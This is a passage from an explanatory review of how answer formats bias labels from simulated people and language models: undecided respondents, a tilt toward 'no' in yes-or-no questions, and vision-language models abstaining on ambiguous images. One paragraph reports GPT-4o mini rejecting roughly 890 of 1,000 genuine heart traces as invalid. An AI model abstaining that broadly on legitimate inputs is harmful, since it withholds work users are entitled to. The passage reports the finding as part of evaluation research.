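$$r = \sum_j w_j\,|d_j|, \qquad k = \sum_j w_j\,d_j$$

$r$ measures how much is at stake, and $k$ measures which side is ahead and by how much. The person was indifferent if $r$ was below 0.25, and conflicted if $r$ was at least 0.25 but the size of $k$ was less than a quarter of $r$. For example, suppose two priorities each have a weight of 0.5, and the first option is better by 0.8 on one and worse by 0.7 on the other. Then $r$ is 0.75 and $k$ is only 0.05, so a lot is at stake but the two priorities nearly cancel out.

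The learning program assumed that people always answer by weighing everything together, with some random noise. Flanigan and Si then had undecided people instead toss a fair coin, follow their most important priority that clearly favoured one side, or pick the option most like themselves.

| How undecided people chose | Direction of the error in the weights | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
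| Fair coin | Towards neither the top priority nor the person's own traits | 0.5% | 21% |
| Fixed priority | Too much weight on the top priority in 38 of 40 runs | 1.1% | 17% |
| Similarity to self | Towards the person's own traits in 35 of 40 runs | 2.6% | 39% |

The losses measure how much worse the resulting decisions were by the person's true priorities, as a share of the gap between the best and worst choices. A fair coin doesn't push the weights in either of the two directions tested, but it still adds error, and its worst-case loss was higher than that of the fixed priority. Although the fixed priority distorts the weights more systematically, it exaggerates something the person does care about.

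When a model must label doubtful cases, its behavior is probably closer to following a fixed rule than to choosing at random, because its repeated answers are highly correlated. If it always resolves doubt in the same direction, its labels will be biased that way, and collecting more of them won't correct the bias.

Flanigan and Si also let the simulated people say that they were undecided. With wider zones of indecision (0.4 instead of 0.25), the total error in the weights after 100 questions, on a scale that runs to 2, was 0.014 when the program used the undecided answers. It was 0.16 when people had to choose, even though they resolved their doubts exactly as the program assumed, and 0.34 when the program discarded the undecided answers. An undecided answer shows that the competing considerations are nearly balanced or that little is at stake, and discarding it loses that information.

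A single "can't decide" option worked almost as well as separate options for conflict and indifference. But the simulated people reported their indecision honestly, and the program chose its questions to make the most of these reports. Real people might use the option to avoid thinking about a hard choice, which would reduce the benefit.

### A shift towards "no"

Yes-or-no formats can push a model's answers toward "no". Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, to answer as survey respondents with given backgrounds. The models judged 210 statements of opinion on a scale from 0 to 10 or with yes or no. If ratings above the midpoint count as support, the models supported 74.5% of the statements on the scale but only 60.7% with yes or no.

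A bias against the word "yes" doesn't fully explain the drop. When the models answered with numbers instead, support was 65.7% with 1 for support and 0 for opposition, and 58.7% with the numbers reversed. However, the size of the drop depends on the lowest rating the researchers counted as support. A respondent who rates a statement 6 out of 10 might reasonably answer no to a yes-or-no question.

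A second experiment used 213 news headlines, which human readers had already rated.

| How the models answered | Headlines judged positive |
|---|---|
| Scale from 1 to 6 | 39.9% |
| Neutral letters (K or L) | 24.6% |
| "Is this headline positive?" | 23.2% |
| "Is this headline negative?" | 59.3% |

The two questions in the last rows call for the same judgment, but the share of headlines judged positive more than doubled when "no" meant positive. The models were therefore biased towards the word "no" as well as towards negative judgments. Compared with the human ratings, the models' ratings on the scale had no significant overall bias. Their two-way answers were biased towards negative, though the interval for that bias only just excluded zero.

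More samples with the same wording would only measure this shift more precisely. Asking the question both ways at least exposes it. The two wordings average 41.3%, close to the result on the scale. But the neutral letters gave a much lower figure, so averaging opposite wordings isn't a dependable correction.

### Permission to abstain on ambiguous images

Whether an "unknown" option helps depends on whether the model can recognise the ambiguity. Wang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*, tested models that read images, including GPT-4o mini and several Qwen models. An earlier version, *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?* (2025), gives the detailed results.

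In one test, the models sorted 1,000 everyday images into ten categories, such as dogs and cars. Their accuracy fell as the researchers added more visual noise. When prompted to answer "unknown" if an image was too ambiguous, the models rejected more of the noisy images and were much more accurate on the rest.

The researchers tried the same approach on 5,000 images from Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers classify galaxies by shape. They used the volunteers' disagreement as a measure of ambiguity. The models became less accurate as disagreement rose, and the option to abstain improved their accuracy only slightly.

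Repeated sampling failed in the same way. The researchers had the models describe each image several times and measured how much the descriptions differed. The descriptions of everyday images varied more as the noise increased, but those of galaxies varied about equally whether or not the volunteers agreed. Agreement among repeated classifications also stayed about the same. A program that relied on either measure would have missed the galaxies the volunteers disagreed about.

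Wang and Nalisnick think the models lacked the necessary knowledge of astronomy. A difference between the two kinds of ambiguity may also explain part of the result. Anyone can see noise, but a galaxy's shape can fall between two categories even when the image looks clear. Noticing that requires knowledge of the boundary between the categories.

Models can also abstain far too much on specialist images. In a third test, they had to classify heart traces as normal or abnormal and reject drawings of random lines. GPT-4o mini rejected all 500 drawings, but its published precision of 0.36 implies that it also rejected about 890 of the 1,000 real traces. Qwen 2 7B, however, made almost no mistakes in deciding what to reject.

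*A General-Purpose VLM Can Teach an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) found that three newer open models, including Qwen3.5-9B, were still too unreliable to label galaxy shapes on their own. The researchers instead used a model's answers to train a specialised classifier, and its uncertainty to choose which galaxies people should label.
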